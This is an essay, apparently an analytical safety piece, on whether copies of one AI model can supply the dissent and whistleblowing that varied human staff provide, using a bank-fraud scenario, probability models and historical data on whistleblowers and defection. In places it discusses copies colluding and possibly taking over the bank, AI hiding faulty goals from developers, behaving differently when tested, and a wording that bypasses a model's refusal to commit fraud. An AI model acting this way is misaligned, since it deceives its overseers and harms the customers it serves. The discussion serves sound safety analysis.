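Philosophers disagree about which way of reasoning is rational. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and copy 12 cannot change what happens in another session. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should prefer the choice that would be the best news, and copy 12's silence would be good news about copy 612. The bank needs to know which way its model reasons, but it does not need to settle which way is rational.

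The copies do not have to be perfect duplicates. Let *p* be the chance that copy 612 makes the same choice as copy 12, whichever choice that is. If copy 12 stays silent, it can expect an average of 3*p* days. If it informs, it gets 1 day with probability *p* and 5 days otherwise, an average of 5 − 4*p*. Silence is better when 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A copy that reasons this way will therefore inform on another copy unless the two are very similar.

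The bank could raise the reward for informing alone. If that reward is *R* days, silence is better only when *p* is greater than *R*/(*R* + 2). A reward of 18 days raises the threshold to 90 per cent, and a reward of 198 days raises it to 99 per cent. But no such reward would tempt a perfect duplicate, because it would expect never to inform alone. A better solution is to reward copies well even when they both inform. If each then received four days, informing would beat silence however the copies reasoned. The bank would have to stop the copies from inventing crimes to collect the reward. The reward may also fail if silence gives the copies a good chance of taking over the bank, which could be worth far more to them than three days.

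How often copies agree does not by itself determine *p*. Two people who each independently choose tea on nine mornings out of ten will usually match, but if one picks coffee today, the other is no more likely to do so. Copies may similarly agree most of the time because both nearly always inform, while sampling decides the rare exceptions separately in each session. The argument for silence requires that one copy's choice be evidence of what the other will choose. Experiments would have to establish how strong that evidence is in real models.

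Alexander discussed a stronger version of this worry, which he attributed to Yudkowsky: extremely capable AI systems might find mathematical ways to make binding agreements with each other without communicating, and people could not intercept or join these agreements. Alexander agreed that this would be a very bad sign. He took some comfort that human geniuses do not seem able to do it, and he expected AI to become good at safety research before it gained this ability. Ordinary copies may need less skill, though, since each can predict another by considering what it would do itself.

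One possible remedy is training models to treat their copies as strangers, even when they know they are copies. One critic of Drexler's approach said that this would be a great relief if anyone knew how to do it. Until someone does, it would be wise for the bank to avoid questioning its copies in identical circumstances. If copy 12 knows that copy 612 has seen different evidence, received different instructions and may face a different offer, it has less reason to expect copy 612 to make the same decision it does.

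### The advantage of a shared refusal

People who try to divide copies assume that the copies are untrustworthy. But if training has given a model a firm disposition to refuse serious wrongs, differences between its copies could only weaken that disposition.

Human variety produces accomplices as well as dissenters. Suppose a general needs 100 soldiers to storm a parliament and has an army of 10,000. Even if 95 per cent of them would refuse, 500 might agree, and he can look for the most ambitious, resentful or obedient soldiers. An army of 10,000 copies of one model would be very useful to him if the model were willing to help with a coup, but if the model refuses, every copy does, and he has nobody to recruit.

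The refusal that Anthropic wants from Claude depends on this idea. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to see itself as one of the many hands that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help. Such refusals once had to come from soldiers and officials.

Another proposal uses the law as the common standard. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. It considers the prospect of agents that can do computer work as well as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes, and such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, defines a law-following AI as one that follows a chosen set of human rules as if they applied to it the same way they apply to a person, whether or not the person it works for wants it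 to.

At the bank, a law-following copy would refuse to open the false accounts because that is fraud, without having to judge how much deception a decent bank may practise. That makes its behaviour easier to predict, and people who disagree about ethics may still agree that a bank's software should not commit fraud. The same rule matters even more in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that before officials give government power to AI agents, somebody must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed to break it. The AI clerks in every office would then refuse a minister's order to open citizens' letters without a warrant.

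Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, explains that under this proposal AI agents could have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. She looks for precedents in existing law, including one from Spain, and examines whether developers could technically align an agent with the law. Supporters present the idea with some caution. The introduction to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describes law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" form of the technology.

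Sameness should also make good behaviour easier to check. A bank that tests one copy of a model learns something about every copy it will run, whereas interviewing one job applicant reveals very little about the next. The bank can put the copy through 10,000 invented situations, involving for example a forged signature, a threatening manager or a plausible excuse, and repeat them as often as it likes. No human employee would put up with this, and many would soon realise that they were being tested. A capable AI may realise it too, so the tests are informative only if it behaves the same way when it thinks it is not being tested.

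If the tests reveal a fault, the developer can retrain the model once and replace every copy it controls the same afternoon. A police force that discovers bribery among its officers may spend years on training, dismissals and trials, and some officers will still take bribes. However, the developer can't replace copies of the old weights on other people's computers, whether someone stole them or the developer published them.

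Even if every copy refuses, the plotter may turn to another AI or find enough willing people to do the work. Someone then has to report him, and a model trained to refuse may not be trained to report. Similarly, a law that forbids an employee to commit fraud may not require her to report it.

### When the shared disposition has a hidden fault

Anthropic warns in its constitution that the choices of a model's copies are correlated. The copies therefore share faults as widely as virtues. If a bank uses copies of a model with a dishonest disposition, there may be no honest copy among them.

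Alexander explained why developers might not notice a fault in an AI's goals. Most faults in new technology are obvious, as when rockets explode on the launch pad, programs crash or chatbots invent references, so the makers see them and repair them. But a clever AI has a reason to hide a fault in its goals. Alexander compared it to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union. If he is sensible, he behaves like a patriot, spends years getting into the CIA and waits for something worth passing on.

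Few people could manage this, since most are poor liars and want to get on with ordinary life. An AI might be better at it. Developers would then fix only the faults that AI systems failed to conceal, and being able to correct every copy at once would not help with the rest. Alexander wrote that asking apparently loyal AI systems to guard against disloyal ones could be like forming an anti-Soviet unit entirely from Soviet spies. This thought experiment does not show that any model has such a fault, but it fits copies especially well, because if one guard is a spy, the others with the same weights probably are too.

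Even a fault that is discovered may not be corrected. Alexander imagined people deciding that one cake robot had gone mad in one odd situation, and that the others were surely fine. This would be bad reasoning about copies, because the failure of one is evidence about all of them. But while managers at a bank could easily dismiss one dishonest clerk, withdrawing the bank's only model might force it to close that day, so they would have a strong incentive to call the failure a freak event.

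Criminals can also benefit from testing a single copy. Suppose the model refuses to open false accounts unless the request describes them as part of a routine "account migration". A banker who discovers this wording in one private session can use it in a thousand others. With human clerks, he would need a separate excuse for each one who became suspicious, and an excuse that satisfied one clerk might make another call the regulator. Developers should look for such phrases before criminals do, but a single important phrase that they miss is enough for a criminal.

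### Who decides what every copy will refuse

Even if developers can solve these problems and give every copy a reliable disposition, somebody still has to choose that disposition. The consciences of human clerks come from parents, schools, churches, friends and their own experience, so no single person can rewrite them all, whereas a company can change the disposition of every copy of its model with one round of training.

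Anthropic treats *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on its vision for Claude. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) criticise the comparison with a real constitution, arguing that the language of constitutions and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape an AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it. A national constitution is supposed to restrain the people who govern under it. Anthropic can ask Claude to refuse even Anthropic, but it also writes the constitution and trains the model.

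Making the constitution hard to change would not necessarily be safer. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* calls it at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced, and argues that it is much too early to make amendments difficult. New facts will emerge, and people will learn how far they can trust Claude. But if Anthropic can easily improve the document, a bad leader of the company could also easily make it worse.

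The model's obedience to correction raises the same problem. According to the summary in *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic wants its current models to avoid undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. This is sensible if the model may have a hidden fault, since people must be able to retrain it. But if a plotter controls the retraining, a model that accepts correction may stop refusing to help the plot. A model that resists corrections it considers clearly unethical might also resist an honest attempt to repair its judgement. The protection then depends on whether the model can tell appropriate oversight from a takeover, and on whether other people can see who is changing it and why.

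Law-following AI moves some of the choice from companies to legislatures and courts, which work more publicly. But the definition refers to "some defined set" of rules, and someone must decide which rules belong in it. Governments can also change the law, so a dictator who controls parliament may make it a crime to criticise him, and a perfectly law-following police force would then arrest his critics. Human officers have sometimes deliberately enforced such laws badly. A model would do so only if its developers had given it some standard above the current law, and someone would again have to decide whose standard to use.

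Ngo pointed to one obstacle to such concentration of power in discussing Wei Dai's prediction that whole economies might run on copies of one AGI. If the copies all try to do what one person wants, handing them the economy makes that person a dictator, and it is often hard to persuade people to accept a dictator. Because this obstacle depends on people objecting, it is strongest before the handover. Afterwards, a bad choice may be very hard to undo. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Human regimes have so far had to rely on successors who might see things differently, but a ruler with a saved copy of a loyal AI could appoint the same successor every time.

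## The chance that a group contains a dissenter

All three views depend on how likely a group of a thousand workers is to include one who would report a fraud. Arithmetic can show how much the chance of a report falls when the workers resemble each other, but not how honest clerks or AI models are.

Suppose that each of the bank's human clerks has a 1 per cent chance of telling the regulator about the false accounts, and that no clerk's decision affects another's. The 1 per cent is only a convenient figure, since history gives no more than rough estimates of how often real conspirators talk. As with the fifty managers whom the banker had to recruit, multiply together each clerk's chance of silence, here 0.99. For a hundred clerks the result is about 37 per cent. For a thousand it is about 0.004 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them informs is about 99.996 per cent. If N people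 each inform with probability p, the chance of at least one informer is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Even if the banker hires carefully enough that each employee is ten times less likely to talk, so that p is 0.1 per cent, a staff of a thousand still has a 63 per cent chance of including an informer.

Now suppose that the workers are copies of one model. There is a 1 per cent chance that training has made every copy always report this kind of fraud, and a 99 per cent chance that it has made every copy never report it. The chance of a report is then 1 per cent, whether the bank runs a thousand copies or a million. A thousand clerks and a thousand copies both include ten informers on average, but the clerks nearly always include roughly ten, while the copies are all informers one time in a hundred and otherwise include none.

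### Groups that are partly alike

Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often describe them with a beta-binomial model, which, as *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys* explains, has two stages. First, one chance of informing is drawn for the whole group. Then each member decides separately, using that chance. A correlation parameter between 0 and 1 measures how much the chance varies between groups. At 0, every group has the same chance and the members are independent, while at 1, the first draw determines what every member does.

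If the average chance of informing is 1 per cent, even a correlation of 0.1 means that learning one member would inform raises the chance that any other member would to about 11 per cent.

Suppose the members are asked one at a time. With an average chance of informing of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, the model puts the chance that the next member informs, after n have stayed silent, at 0.09 ÷ (9 + n). (The 9 is 1 divided by the correlation, minus 1, and 0.09 is 1 per cent of 9.) The chance falls because each silence is a little more evidence that the group's members are all disinclined to inform. The first member informs with probability 0.09 ÷ 9, or 1 per cent. If the first is silent, the second informs with probability 0.09 ÷ 10, or 0.9 per cent. After a hundred silent members the chance is 0.08 per cent, and by the thousandth member it is about one in 11,000.

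To find the chance that all thousand stay silent, multiply the thousand separate chances of silence:

(8.91 ÷ 9) × (9.91 ÷ 10) × (10.91 ÷ 11) × … × (1007.91 ÷ 1008) ≈ 0.65

The chance of at least one informer is therefore about 35 per cent. With 10,000 members, the product falls only to 0.53, and the chance rises to about 47 per cent. The same method gives the other figures below, all for an average chance of 1 per cent.

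| Correlation | 100 members | 1,000 members | 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 35% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.1, a group of a thousand is about as likely to produce a report as 43 independent clerks, and a group of ten thousand is about as likely as 63. A 99 per cent chance of a report would require 459 independent clerks, but more than 10^23 members of the correlated group.

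The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts by real language models. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematical problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt failed shrank very fast, as the formula for independent clerks predicts. Averaged over all the problems, failure shrank much more slowly, because the model had almost no chance of solving a minority of them and extra attempts at those barely helped. Ten times as many attempts cut the average measure of failure by only about a third for the smallest model and a little over half for the largest. These data concern mathematics and can't be used to estimate a rate of honesty. But they show how copies of one model can behave independently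 on each task and still provide little variety on tasks that the model hardly ever gets right.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that this slow improvement depends on how many of the chances lie close to zero. The average and correlation in the table are therefore not enough to determine how often a group produces a report. For example, two groups can both have an average of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1 but produce reports at very different rates. In the first, there is a 9 per cent chance that the model is one whose copies each inform about 11 per cent of the time, and otherwise no copy ever informs. A thousand copies of this kind produce a report only 9 per cent of the time, and adding more does not help. In the second, each copy always has at least a 0.5 per cent chance of informing, and occasionally a much higher one, so a thousand copies produce a report more than 99 per cent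 of the time. A developer who wants copies to report serious crimes should therefore worry less about the average rate than about situations in which the rate is practically zero.

### Identical weights and independent choices

Copies with identical weights can still act independently, just as repeated rolls of one die are independent, so identical weights alone do not place copies in the bottom row of the table. Suppose that a model reports the forged signatures in 1 per cent of the sessions in which it sees them, and that which sessions those are depends only on random sampling. A thousand copies will then produce at least one report 99.996 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the independent clerks.

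The chance of a dissenter depends on how much of the variation the copies share and how much arises anew in each run. Copies have the same weights and usually the same standing instructions, but sampling and the rest of their context can differ. The human clerks at a real bank also share a boss, an induction course and a fear of dismissal, so they do not belong in the top row either. Copies probably share more than clerks do, but how much more has to be measured.

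Measuring the chance that a group of copies contains a dissenter takes repeated tests. If a researcher shows one copy a fraud and it stays silent, the model might never report that fraud, or it might report it in 1 per cent of sessions. Showing a hundred copies a different fraud each would reveal only the average reporting rate. The researcher has to run the same fraud many times to see how much the copies' responses vary through random sampling, and then vary the fraud, the instructions and the model to see how the factors the copies shared affected their responses.

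Variety from sampling is also less secure than variety among people, because whoever runs the model controls much of it. Most programs that run language models have a setting for randomness. If a banker turns it down so far that the program always picks the most likely next word, and gives every copy the same documents, the copies will all behave in nearly the same way.

He can also rehearse the scheme on a hundred copies in sealed sessions, from which no message can reach the regulator. If none of them tries to report it, the chance that a further thousand copies will include an informer drops from 35 per cent to about 19 per cent in the beta-binomial example. Rehearsing with a hundred independent clerks would not change the chance of an informer among the next thousand.

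### When dissenters wait for each other

The formula suits a whistleblower, who can act alone, but not a strike or a mutiny. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold reflects a person's situation as well as their courage.

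Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before they will join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, then the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The crowds differ in only one person's threshold, yet a reporter would describe the first as a mob and the second as respectable citizens watching one deranged person.

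The spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve centred on 25. When the spread, measured by the standard deviation, is below about 12.2, at most about six people end up rioting. Just above that point, the number jumps to nearly 100. The outcome also depends on who happens to gather. If a city's thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99 and 100 of its people gather at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that the crowd contains nobody willing to start, and a 51 per cent chance that it produces one rioter or none.

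The same reasoning that applies to the rioters applies to bank workers deciding whether to stop work on the false accounts. If the workers are copies with identical thresholds and can all see one another, they all stop at once when the threshold is 0, and none of them stops when it is higher, even if every copy would gladly be the second to object. If the threshold is 1, a single human clerk who stops work, or one copy with special instructions to object first, would bring in the other 999. One participant could also start a conspiracy this way if the copies were waiting for someone to begin one.

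Whether dissent spreads depends heavily on who can see whom. In Granovetter's simulations, giving friends more weight than strangers usually broke the chain that brought in all 100 people. The limits on messages that Drexler recommends to prevent collusion would therefore also let a crooked manager hide objectors from one another.

### Variety also supplies culprits

The formula applies to bad actors as well as dissenters. If each clerk independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a thief, a group of a thousand almost certainly includes at least one. A thousand copies of one AI whose honesty depends on a single draw with the same odds have a 99 per cent chance of including no thieves and a 1 per cent chance of all being thieves.

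Whether the varied staff or the copies are more dangerous depends on how many people the crime needs. One embezzler can empty an account, so the varied staff is the greater danger for that crime. If the crime needs a hundred accomplices who all come forward unprompted, the independent clerks will practically never supply them, since they include about ten thieves on average, while the copies will supply them one time in a hundred. Variety therefore nearly eliminates a small risk of large conspiracies but produces a steady supply of lone offenders. Societies that fear a lone offender with a very destructive weapon may decide that variety is not worth that risk.

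Sampling can produce lone offenders among copies too. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) noted that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests before it answers billions. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, yet a million sessions will contain about a hundred cases. Jones and colleagues estimated such risks by measuring how likely each test request was to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolating from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

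The problem remains even when every member of a group wants the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered such a group, in which each member can take some step alone and estimates its value with some error. If the step is in fact harmful, a bigger group is more likely to contain somebody who overrates it and goes ahead. In one of their examples, the harm is as large as the typical error. A single member then has about a 16 per cent chance of overrating the step enough to take it, and in a group of four the chance that somebody does is about 50 per cent. This may have happened in Australia in 1859, when many people could have released rabbits but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few could do little harm.

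Whistleblowers can suffer from this curse. Suppose the bank makes an unusual but honest transfer, and each clerk has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for theft. A thousand independent clerks will almost certainly send the regulator at least one false report. A thousand copies that share the same judgement have a 99 per cent chance of sending none. But if they are wrong, the regulator receives a thousand matching accusations and may take them for overwhelming proof.

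Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone, for example by imagining how everyone else who could act would vote. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should do so if the benefit seems positive. If four people can act, each should wait until the benefit seems at least as large as a typical error in estimating it. A developer could train copies to be cautious for the same reason, since thousands of them may see the same transfer. This would reduce false alarms, but also the chance that any copy reports a real fraud.

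*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* acknowledges this cost in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret, so an imaginary vote among them would have kept him quiet. The paper responds that the vote could include outsiders, and that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, emphasises its admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. The disagreement matters less for the banker's scheme, because the curse assumes that everyone in the group means well. If most of the staff have agreed to cheat customers, their votes are a poor guide to whether someone should report the cheating.

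### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat each worker's chance of informing as fixed, but a banker can change it. If he dismisses the first clerk who asks awkward questions, fear may lower everyone else's chance at once. He can also mislead people, perhaps by telling them that the lawyers have approved the accounts. If most of the staff believe the same lie, even very different people act alike, so he causes part of the correlation in a human group.

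In *Threshold Models Revised*, Macy and Evtushenko list several other forces that social scientists use to explain why collective action is hard to predict, including the fear of disapproval, the burden of taking part and the temptation to let others do the work. That temptation can cancel the advantage of a larger group. If ten thousand clerks each assume that somebody else will call the regulator, and each clerk's chance of calling falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the group is no more likely to include a caller than a group of one thousand clerks who each have a 1 per cent chance.

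A report also has to reach someone who believes it. If the regulator has only a one in ten chance of taking each clerk's report seriously, independently of the others, the chance that a thousand clerks expose the fraud falls from 99.996 per cent to about 63 per cent. Disbelief can also be correlated across reports. A regulator who has decided that one copy's accusation was a malfunction has an obvious reason to dismiss the same accusation from every other copy of that model, even if the later copies have better evidence.

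## How far dissent has contained human wrongdoing

Replacing a bank's varied clerks with copies of one AI removes a safeguard only if their variety protected people. The historical record can't fully settle whether it did, because it omits frauds that nobody reported and frauds that a banker gave up because he doubted his staff would keep quiet. Researchers can study only the wrongdoing that came to light and the occasions when soldiers or police openly disobeyed.

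### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied alleged fraud at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought between 1996 and 2004, then dropped smaller and foreign firms, suits that judges dismissed, and suits that settled for less than $3 million, since a firm may pay a small sum to end a baseless suit. A few further exclusions left 216 cases.

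Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles on each fraud case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light. It was often not the person the newspapers later made famous. The press called executive Sherron Watkins the whistleblower at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

In 152 of the cases, someone other than the firm's own management or board revealed the fraud. Employees revealed 17 per cent of these, or about 26 frauds, the largest share of any group. Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) revealed 14.5 per cent, financial analysts about 14 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, revealed only 7 per cent. The employees' true share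 may be higher, because some may have secretly tipped off the journalist or regulator who got the credit.

Money had a large effect on whether employees reported fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Health-care companies earn much of their revenue from the government, so their staff have the best chance of such a reward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in all other industries. Those who won a reward collected $46.7 million on average.

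Informers who received no reward often suffered for informing. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the informer stayed anonymous. Of those named publicly, 82 per cent said the company had sacked them, forced them out or substantially changed their job. Many said they would not inform again.

Hospital billing clerks seem unlikely to be three times as honest as clerks elsewhere, or to vary more in character. The gap between 41 and 14 per cent therefore has more to do with the law than with variety of character. However, employees still exposed some frauds in industries where they could expect little except trouble. Some wanted to avoid prosecution for their own part, but others probably acted on conscience. A firm whose staff all had the same weak conscience might have had no such informer.

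These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies were its clients in 2001. They all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, while journalists and short sellers searched the same companies for similar frauds.

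The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal. Suppose extra scrutiny turned up old frauds at 3 per cent of Andersen's former clients, and ordinary scrutiny at 1 per cent of other companies. Ordinary scrutiny would then catch at most a third of frauds, and fewer if the extra scrutiny missed some. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate was about a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. They concluded that about one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year, though all the cases were allegations that never reached a verdict.

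Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose about 4 per cent of large corporate frauds, since they exposed about 26 of 216 known frauds and two frauds in three never become known. This estimate is rough because the studies define fraud slightly differently, and some employees would have spoken up if a short seller hadn't exposed the fraud first. Even so, 4 per cent is far below the near-certain exposure that the informer formula gave for a thousand independent clerks with a 1 per cent chance each. If a hundred people knew about a typical fraud and decided independently, each would have had roughly a one in 2,500 chance of exposing it.

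Informers may do more good by deterring executives from fraud than by exposing them. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies subject to state laws that reward informers with companies that were not, and found that such laws can help deter fraud. If so, some executives consider who might report them before they commit fraud. No one has counted the frauds deterred by the fear that staff would report them without a reward, so the 4 per cent is a poor measure of dissenters' overall effect.

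### How often conspirators talk

The arithmetic of informers used a 1 per cent chance of talking because it was convenient. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to find a real figure. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed so many people that one of them would have talked by now. If N people share a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in any year, his model puts the chance that it comes out within t years at

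1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

The part in the inner brackets, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is the informer formula applied to a single year. Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the United States National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to observe the disease. The third was a scandal at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whose forensic experts gave misleading evidence in court. Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, its chance of exposure had reached at least one half.

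| Secret | People who might have leaked it | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

If 1,000 employees had to keep the bank's false accounts secret for ten years, the chance of exposure would be 4 per cent at the lowest of these rates and 89 per cent at the highest. That range is too wide to estimate the banker's risk precisely from these three cases. Even the highest rate is only about a fortieth of the 1 per cent used in the earlier examples.

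Grimes meant his rates to be low. He counted the NSA's entire staff, though most presumably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher.

Grimes also used only secrets that came out, which pushes his estimate the other way. If governments ran ten programmes like PRISM and one leaked within six years, the true leak rate would be about a seventh of the one his method gives for the exposed programme alone. Grimes admitted that this might bias his estimate, but he thought his other cautious assumptions more than made up for it. Hagen was not persuaded, and argued in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that some kinds of conspiracy probably do not tend to fail, though neither of them can count the secrets that people kept.

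The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators fell over time, for example because they died, its formula could show a falling chance that the secret had already come out. That is impossible, since a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations and said his conclusions still held because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. A reader signing as mjrobbins (2016) had objected that the conclusions survived only because Grimes had not tested the model on conspiracies that lasted long enough for deaths to matter.

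Grimes's assumption that any leak is enough matters more to the question of variety than the error does, and his own examples count against it. Doctors in the Tuskegee study published results in scientific journals, and some people questioned its ethics in the 1960s, but it continued until Peter Buxtun's disclosures in 1972. Between 1992 and 1997, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about bad forensic work, and they ignored him. The FBI had a dissenter but nobody in authority who would listen to him, and employing more varied scientists would not have changed that.

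### Soldiers and policemen who refuse

A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd can make a difference without anyone believing him, but usually only if other soldiers refuse too. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. When the government responded with violence, defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. They counted only large breakdowns in obedience as defections, not individual desertions.

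That is better evidence for dissent than the corporate figures, but it doesn't explain many of the successes. Such defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, so many governments lost while their soldiers still obeyed. In several of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and officials may have withdrawn their support when the soldiers did not. The list of campaigns also omits protests that governments crushed before anyone recorded them as campaigns, and in those the soldiers presumably obeyed.

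It is also hard to tell whether defections bring a government down or soldiers abandon one that is already falling. Research summarised by Peace Science Digest suggests that forces decide whether to defect partly by judging which side will win. If so, an army of very different men can behave much as an army of copies would, because each man watches the others. They all stay until the government looks finished and then leave together, like the people in Granovetter's square who would riot only once enough others had begun.

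Governments can also make defection rarer without recruiting more obedient soldiers. The same Peace Science Digest summary reports that, in an average country, the likelihood of defection in a given year of a campaign is 76 per cent when the security forces are hardly specialised and 14 per cent when they are moderately specialised. Defection is more common where governments split their forces into rival units that can stop each other's coups. The soldiers may be equally varied under each arrangement, but how a government organises them has a large effect on whether that variety leads to defection.

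Defection also covers acts with very different consequences. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) called the evidence that nonviolent protest causes defection "limited and mixed", and thought one reason was that researchers had grouped these acts together. They found that nonviolent campaigns made soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, whereas desertion and changing sides were more likely in violent campaigns. A soldier who shirks may spare the people he was sent to attack, but the government can still send someone else.

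In May 1989 the Chinese government ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, to bring his troops to Beijing and enforce martial law against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. Xu refused, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took his army into the city, where soldiers killed at least several hundred people on the night of 3 June and the following morning. Xu was brave and held a senior post, but his refusal delayed the government only for as long as it took to replace him.

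Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a unit that had many more dissenters. Reserve Police Battalion 101 consisted of about 500 Germans, mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. In July 1942 its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, including the women and children. Visibly distressed, he said that any older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. Others hid, searched houses slowly, or asked to stop once the shooting had begun. Browning estimated that between 10 and 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it in one of these ways. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day.

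Trapp protected those who declined, but the battalion still shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced about 45,000 more onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

The massacre at Józefów is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few dissenters make a large group safe. The policemen differed from each other and refusing carried little risk, but the dozens who refused did not stop the killing. If 20 per cent of 500 men will not shoot, 400 still will, more than the killing required. Those who stepped out mostly said they were too weak for the work, which did not challenge the men who stayed. They also had no one to report the killing to, because the state that employed them had ordered it.

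### What else keeps people in check

If dissenters expose only a small part of corporate fraud and often fail to stop governments, something else must explain why people live fairly safely among selfish and powerful organisations. One possibility is that nearly everyone shares some basic moral limits. Few executives would poison a reservoir for money, and one who would do it would struggle to find chemists and drivers to help. He may therefore never suggest it, so no informant is needed to stop him. This would explain why companies cheat their shareholders quite often but very rarely try to kill their customers.

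In Battalion 101, shared decency made mass murder harder to organise but did not prevent it. The policemen had not been chosen for fanaticism, and most had grown up long before Hitler took power. Many found the first massacre horrible but took part because their comrades did and an officer had ordered it. Their horror did affect how later operations were carried out. Other units often did the shooting, or the policemen put their victims on trains and did not see them die.

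Basic moral values that most people share also make dissenters more useful. When a clerk reports that her bank is robbing pensioners, she relies on the regulator, newspaper readers and eventually a jury to be as angry about it as she is. She is willing to speak when her colleagues are not, but if her values were also unusual, nobody would care what she reported.

Another explanation is that law and self-interest restrain even people who have no conscience. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 essay about future robots, the economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. They would look for somewhere they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check, and would be unlikely to compare the inhabitants' answers in a survey of values. Hanson thought people should likewise worry less about whether robots share their values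 than about whether both sides live under a law they can accept.

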